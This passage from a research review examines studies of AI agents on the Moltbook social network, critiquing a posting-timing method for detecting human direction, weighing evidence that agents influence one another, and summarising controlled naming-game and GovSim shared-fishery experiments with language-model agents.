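Li treats accounts that post regularly (below 0.5) as autonomous, those that post irregularly (above 1.0) as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were regular, 54.8 per cent were irregular and 29.9 per cent fell in between. The other 82 per cent of accounts posted too rarely to classify, so the irregular group is about one in ten of all accounts in the study.

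Li used an outage as a natural test. After the security breach, the operators took the site offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected the accounts with the most involved owners to return first. In the first six hours after the site reopened on 3 February, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

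Li also found four accounts, with names such as EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, that produced 131,399 comments, or 32 per cent of all the comments collected up to then. Nearly all of them date from a single day, 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. However, their comments were more varied in content than those of ordinary accounts, and Li concedes that this could mean several operators or a deliberate mix of prompts. The 32 per cent figure may be too high, because Li collected 447,043 comments over the fortnight while the site's own counters recorded 3.86 million. If the counters are right and the missing comments came from other accounts, the four wrote about 3.4 per cent. Still, this is the clearest coordination anyone has found on the site, and it probably came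 from a script.

### Tracing six viral stories

For each of six stories, Li searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords, looked up how regularly its author posted, and compared how common the subject was before and after the outage.

| Subject | Earliest post | Timing of that account | Fall in share of posts after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' consciousness | 28 January | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
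| Cryptocurrency promotion | 29 January | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Manifestos against humans | 30 January | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" as a name for the owner | Not given | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| A secret language | Not given | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

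The abstract says that four of the six stories were traced to accounts with irregular timing, but only three were. Li counts the manifestos as the fourth because they declined sharply after the outage. The manifestos were rare even before the outage, at 0.43 per cent of posts, and Crustafarianism accounted for 0.51 per cent. Both were far rarer than someone who had seen only screenshots of the site would have guessed.

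None of the stories began with a regular account, which Li sees as support for the method. But Li could classify only four of the six founding accounts, and regular accounts are a small minority on Moltbook. Four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), and at least three irregular ones 39 per cent of the time. The founders thus look much like everyone else on Moltbook, and the case that they acted on a person's orders depends entirely on whether irregular timing is a sign of human direction, as Li claims.

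The decline after the outage is no better as evidence of human involvement. Li counts a story as human-seeded if its share of posts fell by more than half, as happened with five of the six. The share for "my human" fell more than the shares for consciousness, cryptocurrency or the religion, yet Li attributes that fall to a disruption in the platform's suggestions. The same explanation could apply to consciousness, since the platform also suggested that agents discuss AI life. Some of these subjects may also have become less popular on their own.

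### Why a machine can be irregular

An agent that wakes on schedule doesn't have to post every time. Suppose that it decides afresh at each heartbeat and posts with probability *p*. Its gaps then vary, even though no person ever intervenes, and the coefficient works out as

$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts at one heartbeat in four scores 0.87, which Li classifies as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three heartbeats in four. The length of the heartbeat doesn't affect the score, though sources disagree on it. Li gives four hours or more, Zerhoudi and colleagues give 30 minutes, and Schlicht was already saying about half an hour in January. The unclear group could therefore consist largely of agents that ran without any intervention.

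This simple model never gives a score above 1, but long interruptions in posting do. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, and some owners switch their machines off. An agent that posts every hour from nine to four and is then off until the next morning has seven gaps of one hour and one of 17 hours each day. Its score is 1.8, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced, although the owner only switched off the machine.

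The 44-hour outage interrupted every account. Li's procedure drops gaps shorter than one second and lists no other exclusions, so the outage probably counts as a gap for any account that posted both before and after it. An agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for the fortnight would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its score would be 1.02, just above the threshold for human influence, and an agent that posted every two hours would score 1.5. Over the whole fortnight, 15.3 per cent of accounts were regular. When Li applied the method to shorter windows, the share was 47.9 per cent for accounts active from 3 to 6 February and 39.3 per cent for those active from 7 to 10 February. Li also notes that accounts that looked regular over a short window often looked irregular over a longer one.

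Zerhoudi and colleagues took the 100 busiest accounts still active in March and found that 99 had a coefficient above 0.7, their own threshold for irregular timing. Half of the gaps between one account's 58,995 actions were shorter than 0.012 seconds. No human can post that fast, so these accounts must have run automatically, in bursts with pauses between them. This isn't a direct replication of Li's analysis, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li left comments out. But it shows that automated accounts on Moltbook can have irregular timing.

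### Regular timing with a human behind it

The opposite error is just as easy to make. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that its researchers ran on Moltbook. A timer started each agent every 20 minutes, and the agent then carried out seven steps from a file the researchers had written. Each agent ran about 400 sessions over a week. The schedule was regular, but people had determined what the agents did in every session. When the agents ran into the platform's limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different pace. The restarts made the timing less regular but did not give the agents anything new to say.

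Li acknowledges part of this, writing that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling prompts but would lose some flexibility. For most owners, however, a fixed instruction is no drawback, because it saves them typing. An agent told to "Tell people about the Church of Molt whenever you check in" would preach regularly, but its owner would have chosen the goal. The timing method can at best detect a person who intervenes in the moment, not one who wrote the agent's aims last week.

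### Two versions in five days

Li published a first version of the study on 7 February and a longer one on 12 February. The later version covers more than twice as many posts, requires at least five posts per account instead of three, and calculates gaps from posts alone.

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Regular | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| In between | 36.7% | 29.9% |
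| Irregular | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Link between timing and content | Weak but significant | None found (P = 0.20) |
| Link between timing and type of owner | Weak but significant | None found (P = 0.42) |

In the first version, irregular accounts posted more promotional and formulaic content and more often belonged to owners with no followers. Li argued that this supported the method, because a timing measure that was picking up noise should show no relationship with content or owners. Five days later there was no relationship. In the second version, Li interprets this as a sign that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, but by the standard of the first version, the missing relationship counts against the method. The second version is also unclear about how Li measured content. Li writes in one passage that a language model scored every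 post, and in another that this analysis was not available for the larger dataset.

The second version therefore relies mainly on the outage, but it compares the accounts that returned first with the first version's overall share of irregular accounts, 36.9 per cent, although it now puts that share at 54.8 per cent. A proper comparison would have to recalculate both the overall share and the 87.7 per cent. Li also uses the outage to support the method in two incompatible ways. In one passage, Li says irregular accounts returned first because their owners were paying attention. In another, Li says agents on a heartbeat resumed before their owners did because they needed no reconfiguration, even though the reset had logged out every agent.

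The date of the outage is uncertain. Li's methods section says it began on 31 January, which would make it 68 hours long, but the introduction says 1 February, which fits the reported 44 hours. Li's records also include 101 comments by the four busy accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around the same day. Li says the whole study took less than three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain.

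The outage also can't separate the two kinds of owner that matter most, those who tell their agents what to write and those who let them run by themselves. Someone who reconnects an agent within six hours is certainly interested in it, but may not be directing its posts. A hobbyist who enjoys watching an agent act on its own might be the quickest to log back in.

### What became of the site

In February, Moltbook tried to keep people from posting by introducing a puzzle that a language model can solve quickly and a person can't. A person can still post their own text by having a model solve the puzzle. Meta bought the site on 10 March. By then, most of the early agents had gone. When Zerhoudi and colleagues finished collecting data on 9 March, 92.7 per cent of the accounts that had acted at least five times since the launch had been inactive for more than two days.

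The latest figures come from *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), in which the Brazilian magazine Exame analysed 24,538 posts. On 1 October, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, but it had verified only 214,000 of them, about 7 per cent, and linked them to a person. Ten accounts wrote 52 per cent of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6 per cent for the ten most active accounts in the early weeks. Posts about consciousness fell from 5.4 to 1.1 per cent of the sample, and references to Crustafarianism from 16.7 to 0.7 per cent. Posts about engineering and security now get the most votes, including discussions of whether an agent's permissions should expire. Exame says it can't attribute the change to the purchase from its data, since the sharpest shift came only in June.

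Exame's early figure for the religion is more than thirty times Li's 0.51 per cent. Both figures rely on keywords, so the word lists must differ a lot. Estimates of a subject's popularity on Moltbook are therefore of little use without the word list.

Three of the accounts in Exame's sample posted about every three minutes, at very regular intervals, although the public limit is one post every half hour. Li's method would classify them as autonomous, but Exame calls the pattern a strong sign of automatic scheduling and points out that an operator can still choose the goals and subjects. Exame also found 651 comments that seemed to include the agent's instructions or drafts by mistake, such as a remark that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. These comments are direct evidence of what the agents were told to do, but they don't show who wrote the instructions.

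### Where the shared projects came from

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on timing. The phrase "my human" was in the file that the platform sent to its agents, which is enough to explain its popularity. Owners had an obvious reason to promote cryptocurrency, since a token called MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800 per cent within a day. Li's only evidence of human involvement in the religion and the manifestos is the irregular timing, the decline after the outage and the style. The founding post included the line "63 Prophet seats remain", and Li thinks such absurd precision is a sign of human humour. A language model could easily write the same line, especially with a persona that likes jokes.

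A person quite possibly ordered the first sermon, but nobody has shown this, nor has anybody shown that an agent came up with it unprompted. A third possibility, perhaps the most likely on a site with 88 agents per owner, is that a person wrote a persona or a general instruction and the model turned it into doctrine, so the idea came partly from each. Judged by its source, the church's goal would then count as seeded, even if the owner never read its scripture.

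Finding the founder would also not show whether the followers shared a goal, but the outage accidentally tested whether they would act to keep the church going. The reset cut off every agent at once, and a congregation that cared about its church would have had a reason to gather again. Instead, the religion's share of posts fell to 0.18 per cent and, on Exame's count, it had almost disappeared by the summer. The decline doesn't prove that the agents never cared, because the result would have been the same if owners had lost interest or stopped reconnecting their agents. But the religion provides no example of a group holding on to a purpose after a disturbance.

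Li also reports that, on average, 91 per cent of the material on the six subjects was in new posts and 9 per cent in replies. Li interprets this as people broadcasting content from outside. The share in new posts is probably overstated, because Li had all of the posts but only about a ninth of the comments. Even if the figure were accurate, it would be as consistent with agents separately taking up a suggestion from the same file as with human operators posting the material.

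Li calls for experiments in which the researchers know which agents a person is prompting. Such an experiment would test the timing method better, and it is feasible because the team that ran its own agents on Moltbook already knew every instruction they received. Researchers could run a few hundred such agents, giving some only a persona and others a standing order to preach, and prompting the rest by hand at odd hours. Applying Li's thresholds to their posts would show how often the method mistakes a gap caused by a closed laptop for a sign of human prompting.

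## Whether agents on agent-only platforms influence one another

Even without human help, agents on Moltbook could have pursued a goal together only if what one agent wrote changed what others did. Several teams have looked for this effect, mostly in overlapping public collections of posts, and they disagree. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, conclude that agents respond to rewards, converge on the norms of their communities and enforce them. Li, Li and Zhou (a different team from the Li who studied posting times) conclude in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents interact without influencing each other. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, think that communities grow apart because of who joins and leaves.

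All three teams used the same program to turn posts into lists of numbers, and measured the similarity of the lists by cosine, as Smallville's software does with memories. The teams differed mainly in what they compared.

| Study | Data | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and two co-authors | 4.2 million posts by and comments from 184,909 agents, January to October 2026 | Activity curves on human forums |
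| Feng and colleagues | 1.04 million posts, 148,335 agents, to 28 February | Each agent before and after its most popular post |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 290,251 posts, 38,830 authors, to 8 February | Shuffled votes and randomly chosen posts |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.31 million posts, 120,811 authors, to 9 March | Figures for human platforms |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 377,018 posts in 42 communities, 46,258 agents, to 6 May | Newcomers and long-staying agents |

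### Signs of a society

A Moltbook post that is ten hours old gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a post that is one hour old. Garcia and his co-authors point out that attention on Twitter fades in much the same way. Limited attention alone can produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence that agents influence one another. They also found one clear difference from people. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments tends to have ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Downvotes, the author's standing and contentious subjects did not explain the gap, and its cause is still unknown.

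Feng and colleagues looked at content instead. In each of 189 communities with at least 100 posts, they grouped posts of similar meaning, gave the ten most typical posts of each group to a language model and asked whether these showed a clear norm. The model found one in 406 of 861 groups, and 130 communities had at least one such group. The researchers checked the model's judgement on a wave of posts about mbc-20, a scheme for trading tokens. All of these posts contain the same machine-readable code, and a simple text search for it agreed almost perfectly with the model.

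This check shows that the model can recognise a template, but not how the template spread. On 9 February alone, 356,389 posts contained the code, 96 per cent of that day's total. Agents may have copied it from each other, or a few owners may have given it to their fleets, and the text search can't distinguish between the two. The method is also biased towards finding norms, because grouping similar posts and then picking the most typical ones will produce ten posts that are alike.

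The complaints about mbc-20 are better evidence. Of 886 posts that discussed the wave in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 objected to it, one of them because "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". The agents that complained were reacting to what other accounts did, so there is at least some influence on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues call this norm enforcement, but they counted objections and did not measure whether anyone stopped. Agents also rarely used a simpler sanction, the downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues count 19,340 downvotes on posts against 3.2 million upvotes.

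Feng and colleagues also asked whether approval changes what agents do. For each of 45,275 agents, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60 per cent among agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running total of approval, and about 35 per cent among those with little. They conclude that rewards make agents post more.

Chance alone produces part of this pattern. If an agent has written three posts and each is equally likely to be its most popular, on average a third of its posts will come after that one. For an agent with hundreds of posts, the average is close to a half. Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, so their 35 per cent is about what one would expect if rewards had no effect. The 60 per cent for popular agents exceeds a half, but many of them may have had their best post in early February, when the most agents were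 around to vote.

A similar problem affects the finding that agents drift away from their personas after a popular post. In a sample of 9,214 agents, the similarity between an agent's posts and its public description fell from 0.345 before its most popular post to 0.256 after it. But similarity also declined over agents' first seven days in general, perhaps because they began by introducing themselves and then moved on to other subjects. The study had no comparison group of agents whose posts stayed unpopular.

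Hostility seems to spread too. After a hostile post, 13.7 per cent of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent after other posts. Agents may be copying each other's tone, or some subjects may provoke hostile comments from any agent.

*Agents in the Wild* contains evidence for both sides. It found governance, an economy and a religion within three to five days, but only 4.1 per cent of the links between agents ran in both directions. Its subtitle includes the phrase "the illusion of sociality".

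### Comments that change nothing

Li, Li and Zhou define socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction in an AI-only society. Changes that would have happened anyway, through the agent's own drift or outside events, don't count, so resemblance between agents isn't enough to show socialisation.

They first found that, across the whole site, the average meaning of a day's posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts stayed as varied as before. The average can be stable without agreement, just as the average height of people on a busy street hardly changes from day to day even though their heights differ.

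Next they compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts, for every agent with at least ten posts. Most agents had changed little, and the most active had changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it.

One study tested the effect of votes by taking ten consecutive posts by an agent and checking whether its next ten were closer to the three highest-scoring posts than to the three lowest. Shuffling the scores gave almost the same result, which suggests that agents do not learn from votes. However, by Zerhoudi and colleagues' count, more than half of all posts received no upvotes. When most of an agent's ten posts have a score of zero, the ranking is largely arbitrary and the test has little chance of detecting an effect.

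In the test most relevant to influence, Li, Li and Zhou compared an agent's 20 posts before each comment with its 20 posts after it, to see whether its posts had moved closer to the one it commented on. As a baseline, they did the same with a random post from the same day. The two results were nearly identical, so commenting on a post had no detectable effect on what the agent wrote later.

The average author in the data had written only seven or eight posts, so an agent with 20 posts both before and after a comment was unusually active, and some of these agents may have been simple scripts. An average over 20 posts would also miss small changes, such as an agent adopting a new word or agreeing to join a project after reading a post, because most of its other posts could look the same as before.

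Li, Li and Zhou posted 45 questions asking which agents or posts were worth knowing about. Only 15 got comments, and only one got recommendations that referred to real agents or posts. A group with a shared project would probably answer such questions better. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma predicted replies better than anything else they measured, so a question from a little-known account may get no answer even in a close community.

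Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in their own threads, while Reddit authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of theirs. In 85.6 per cent of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Half of all first comments came within 55 seconds. A classifier trained on human debates and social media found no argumentative link, such as support or disagreement, between 64.6 per cent of comments and the posts above them.

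Garcia and his co-authors found more nested replies in the larger threads. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, only 13.2 per cent were completely flat, and the typical one went three levels deep. The two results are compatible because the typical thread has only two commenters, which leaves little room for replies to replies. If agents do affect each other through conversation, the best place to look is the few long threads.

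### Why so few agents answer back

Reciprocity measures how often attention is mutual. If Ada has commented on a post by Ben, there is a link from Ada to Ben, and it is reciprocal if Ben has also commented on something by Ada. Estimates of the share of reciprocal links are the most consistent figures in the literature on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues put it at 2.9 per cent and Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3 per cent, close to the 4.1 per cent in *Agents in the Wild*.

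Zerhoudi and colleagues compare reciprocity rates on agent-only platforms with rates of 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms, but the 22 per cent is for who follows whom on Twitter, which is a different relationship. The title of *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a direct comparison with Reddit, also suggests that reciprocity is weaker among agents.

Low reciprocity across the whole site could hide small groups whose members do answer each other. If ten agents all comment on each other's posts, they make 90 links, all of them reciprocal. If a script then comments once on each of 2,000 other authors and never gets a reply, the total rises to 2,090 links and reciprocity falls from 100 to 4.3 per cent, though nothing has changed among the ten.

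Moltbook had scripts of this kind. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, two of four busy accounts probably run by a single operator, wrote 330,896 of the 1.84 million comments. A test of whether any groups pursued a shared goal would have to remove such accounts and look for clusters of agents that repeatedly interacted with each other.

### How agents can agree without contact

The two sides are compatible if agents resemble each other for reasons other than contact. For example, copies of one model tend to give similar answers. Models trained on human forums have also learned how posts begin and how people complain about spam, and agents could likewise draw on their training to write a constitution or a creed.

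The platform's checklist could also explain why so many agents commented within a minute and so few went back to their own threads, since every agent that followed it read the same steps in the same order. Owners' templates add to this uniformity. In Feng and colleagues' data, 30.4 per cent of posts had a title that appeared at least three times.

In a study by Feng and colleagues, agents' posts resembled their authors' public descriptions hardly more than those of other agents, which suggests that what agents have in common matters a great deal. The researchers paired posts and comments at random with other agents' descriptions and set a similarity threshold that only 5 per cent of these pairs exceeded. When they used the authors' own descriptions instead, 5.83 per cent of posts and 11.03 per cent of comments exceeded it. The public descriptions may differ from the private prompts, though,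 so the agents' real instructions may have had more effect.

Communities can also grow distinct through sorting. Members of a chess club know more about chess openings than other people, mostly because the club attracts people who like chess. Li, Han and colleagues argue that Moltbook's communities grow distinct in this way. A standard measure of the difference between communities' vocabularies rose by a third between early February and May. Posts became significantly more alike within 12 of the 42 communities and significantly less alike within eight.

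If agents had gradually adapted to their communities, those that stayed longest should have adapted most. Li, Han and colleagues therefore looked separately at agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These agents did not converge significantly in any of the communities that converged overall. Newcomers' first posts already resembled their community's average content, with a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other community. Agents whose posts fitted in better also stayed longer, but only by about two days (3.69 weeks on average compared with 3.40).

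Li, Han and colleagues considered whether newcomers simply post in communities that match their public descriptions. The descriptions explained only 5.6 per cent of the variation in newcomers' similarity to their community. This rules out that simple explanation but doesn't establish that the remaining variation comes from sorting, because single posts vary a lot at random, and the data don't include the private prompts that might explain the choice of community.

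Influence could also produce the same results. A person who joins a forum may need weeks to pick up its jargon, but a language model can pick it up from the page just before writing its first post. The model would then seem to have arrived with the right vocabulary, and it would show no gradual change afterwards because it had already adapted fully.

This possibility also matters for Li, Li and Zhou's negative results. They tested for lasting change, which requires an agent to carry something from one session to the next. They list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, whereas Li, Han and colleagues think the agents have no explicit memory of their own past. If the second view is right, an agent could closely follow whatever it was shown in a session and still appear uninfluenced in every test.

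### What an agent could see before it wrote

Separating influence from a common cause requires knowing what each agent could see. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses a record that makes this possible, though it does not come from an agent-only platform. In June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and they left notes there for each other. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The wiki stored every version of every page, so the researchers could reconstruct what an agent could have read before it wrote.

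They studied 17 cases in which agents had two ways of writing the same thing, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. For each case, they fitted a formula for the probability that an agent writes form A:

$$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$$

Here ρ is the share of form A among the uses the agent can see, μ_A is the probability that it writes A when it can see only B, and μ_B is the probability that it writes B when it can see only A. Both μ_A and μ_B measure habit, meaning what the agent would have written anyway.

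If agents ignore the page and write A 80 per cent of the time because their model is biased towards A, then μ_A is 0.8, μ_B is 0.2 and the bracket is 0. The probability of writing A therefore stays at 0.8 whatever the page contains. If agents copy perfectly, μ_A and μ_B are both 0 and the bracket is 1, so they write A exactly as often as they see it. The bracket therefore measures the strength of copying on a scale from 0 to 1.

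| Type of wording | Habit (μ_A + μ_B) | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Names that agents coined on the wiki | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon" | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Typographic habits, such as capital letters | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Habit was strongest for capital letters and number formats, where a model has its own way of writing, and weakest for newly invented names. The spread of an invention is therefore better evidence of influence than the spread of a style. On Moltbook, tracing the code in the mbc-20 posts would be more useful than tracing the tone of posts about consciousness.

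De Marzo and colleagues also looked at 348 cases in which the most common form on the page differed from the most common recent form elsewhere on the wiki. Agents used the page's form 72 per cent of the time. The record shows only what was available to the agents, not what they read. Agents on the same page also often had the same task, which might have led them to the same wording independently. This is hard to believe for the coined names but quite possible for a choice between "deadline" and "horizon".

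A simple mechanism on the wiki could also explain popularity curves like Moltbook's. De Marzo and colleagues simulated agents that opened a new page 26 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one at random from the latest 100 edits. At least ten authors wrote on 8.4 per cent of the simulated pages, compared with 9.7 per cent on the real wiki. Writing on a page put it back on the list of recent edits, where the next agent could find it, so a few pages attracted many authors even though the simulated agents had no preference for them. Garcia and his co-authors suggest that Moltbook's agents follow majorities and favour popular content, but on the wiki a page's visibility at that moment mattered much more than how many agents had already written on it.

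These simulated agents influence each other heavily, though none of them has a goal. Agents can therefore pass the interaction test in the second section just by copying each other, which gives no reason to think that the group wants anything.

The same analysis on Moltbook would need a record of the feed each agent received when it woke. Researchers who run their own agents there could keep this record, and could also give half of the newcomers a page from a different community before their first post. If the posts resembled the substituted page, the newcomers' apparent fit would come from copying, while sorting would be the better explanation if the posts resembled the community the agents had chosen.

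### Chirper.ai and a charter in California

Chirper.ai, another social network for agents, had about 65,000 of them over several months. Li, Li and Zhou describe it as open and persistent like Moltbook, but without memory for individual agents. If they are right about both sites, an agent on Chirper.ai could be influenced only by what it was shown when it wrote. If Moltbook's long-standing agents changed together and Chirper.ai's did not, memory would be a likely reason.

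The California trial, in which residents' agents drafted a charter on a shared forum, avoids one of Moltbook's problems. Each resident brought one agent, so no single owner could post an idea through 88 accounts. However, the residents belonged to the same community and could talk to each other, which is another possible common cause. If they had discussed a charter beforehand, their agents might have arrived at the forum already in agreement.

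According to the headline of Huxiu's article, the agents also acted as matchmakers 147 times during the month. Arranging a match presumably requires information about one resident to reach another's agent, so this is a more practical form of influence than a shared vocabulary. But each agent could be acting for its own owner, as estate agents for a buyer and a seller do when they arrange a sale.

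The charter is a better candidate for a joint project. To test this, one could ask each of the 239 agents to write a charter alone. If most clauses in the common charter also appeared in many of the solo charters, the forum did little more than collect them. If a clause appeared in no solo charter, and entered the common drafts only after two agents had objected to each other's versions, that would be evidence that the agents had worked it out together.

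## Controlled experiments on shared conventions and shared resources

On Moltbook, researchers mostly had to guess what an agent had read before it wrote. In a laboratory game, they write every prompt and decide which agents meet, so they can check directly whether agents influence one another. Two especially relevant games are the naming game, in which agents score points by saying the same word as a partner, and the fishery, in which agents share a lake that they can empty by overfishing.

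### One round of the naming game

A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting, such as driving on the left, that members of a population follow because others do. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether agents form conventions when nobody directs them. A typical group had 24 copies of one model and a list of ten letters.

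The software draws two agents at random and prompts each to pick a letter for Player 1, who is described as playing a partnership game with Player 2 for 100 rounds. Each agent gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. Each agent's stated objective is to collect as many points as possible for itself. The prompt lists the letters in a new random order each time, so agents can't match simply by picking the first one.

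If one agent says F and the other says J, both lose 50 points. The software adds the two letters, the loss and the new score to each agent's memory, which holds its last five games, and then draws another pair. An agent will probably have a different partner in its next game, but the prompt still calls that partner Player 2. The prompt contains nothing about a population or how many agents use each letter. The researchers told the agents to think step by step but to give the answer first, and capped each output at six tokens (fragments of words), so in effect the agents answered immediately.

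Early games mostly failed, but the agents then settled on one letter. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement within 15 population rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Later papers from the same research group define a population round as as many games as there are agents. If the same definition applies here, 15 rounds would be about 30 games per agent. Groups of 200 agreed about as fast as groups of 24, and agents also agreed when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

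### Forty wins out of forty

Some letters won far more often than others, though all were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. This is partly because agents can start with a preference. Offered the whole alphabet, most Llama 3 agents choose A before they have interacted with anyone, and the group ends up on A. It is harder to explain why some letters win more often when agents start without a preference. To study these cases, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M, asked thousands of agents with empty memories for a first choice, and then ran 40 groups on each model.

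| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

With Llama 3, slightly fewer than half of the agents began with M, yet M won all 40 times. If each group had chosen by tossing a fair coin, that would happen about once in a trillion attempts. Claude's 26 to 14 split is much less striking, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

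The bias appears in how agents react to their first few games. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeat a letter that has just matched and switch after a mismatch, which favours neither letter. By the third game, however, their reactions favour M. An agent that said M to a partner's Q, and then Q to a partner's M, says M next 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history says Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the probability of saying M is 56.3 per cent. Other agents then meet M more often, match on it more often and keep using it, until every agent says M.

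In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested eleven pairs of words on four models. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference and sometimes reversed it. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Bigger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size the same word won every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

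### Agreement before the agents have met

Groups can also agree because their members would have said the same thing anyway. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game on twelve open models, with 24 agents and ten names. Conventions formed reliably in ten of the models. With six models, the agents reached a convention after 50 games, the earliest point at which the measure could detect one. In the five of these with a full surviving record, the agents matched in each of the first 20 games, always on the first name in the list. Because the matches began before the agents had interacted, they can't have come from negotiation.

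All the agents had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the five models still converged on one name, but took 75 to 129 games. So the agents were negotiating to some extent, which the common list had hidden. Their shared preferences for certain names still helped, since a simple simulated population without such preferences needed a median of 2,076 games.

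This problem doesn't affect the contest between Q and M, where the order was random and first choices were close to even. The agreement there must have come from the agents' interactions. Another objection, from Barrie and Törnberg (2025) in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, is that models may recognise the game from their training and know that it ends in agreement. But knowing that groups converge wouldn't help an agent choose between Q and M.

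### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They filled every agent's memory with only successful games using one letter, and added committed agents that always said the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
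|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In controlled experiments with people, the threshold for overturning a convention was about 25 per cent of the group. Claude came close, but the other models didn't, and Llama 2 needed a majority to overturn the convention M. In Bin Tareaf's tests, two models tipped at 20 per cent and five at 30 per cent or more. The threshold also depends on which word is replacing which. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), 3 per cent of a population was enough to move it from one word to another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent.

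The other agents adopted the committed agents' letter even though switching lowered their expected score. Suppose that a fifth of an agent's partners always say Q and the rest say M. On average, the agent earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 points a game if it keeps saying M and loses 20 if it says Q. An agent maximising its points would keep saying M until half of its partners said Q. A fifth was enough to convert the Claude groups, so their agents were probably reacting to recent mismatches more than maximising their points.

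### A lake for five

The naming game has no conflict of interest, because both players always get the same payoff. A shared resource creates one, since each agent gains by taking more but the depletion hurts everyone. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the fish population collapses permanently.

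Five agents can each take ten tons a month from the lake indefinitely, because the 50 tons left behind grow back to 100. If they take twelve each, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. After a second month at twelve, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents would take in the third month.

Piatti and colleagues also framed the same arithmetic as a pasture and as a polluted river, and ran each version five times per model. A model's survival rate is the share of its 15 runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months.

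| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most models emptied the lake almost immediately, which gave each agent about 20 tons. Taking ten tons a month for a year would have given each agent 120 tons, so even a purely selfish agent had reason to hold back if it expected the others to do the same.

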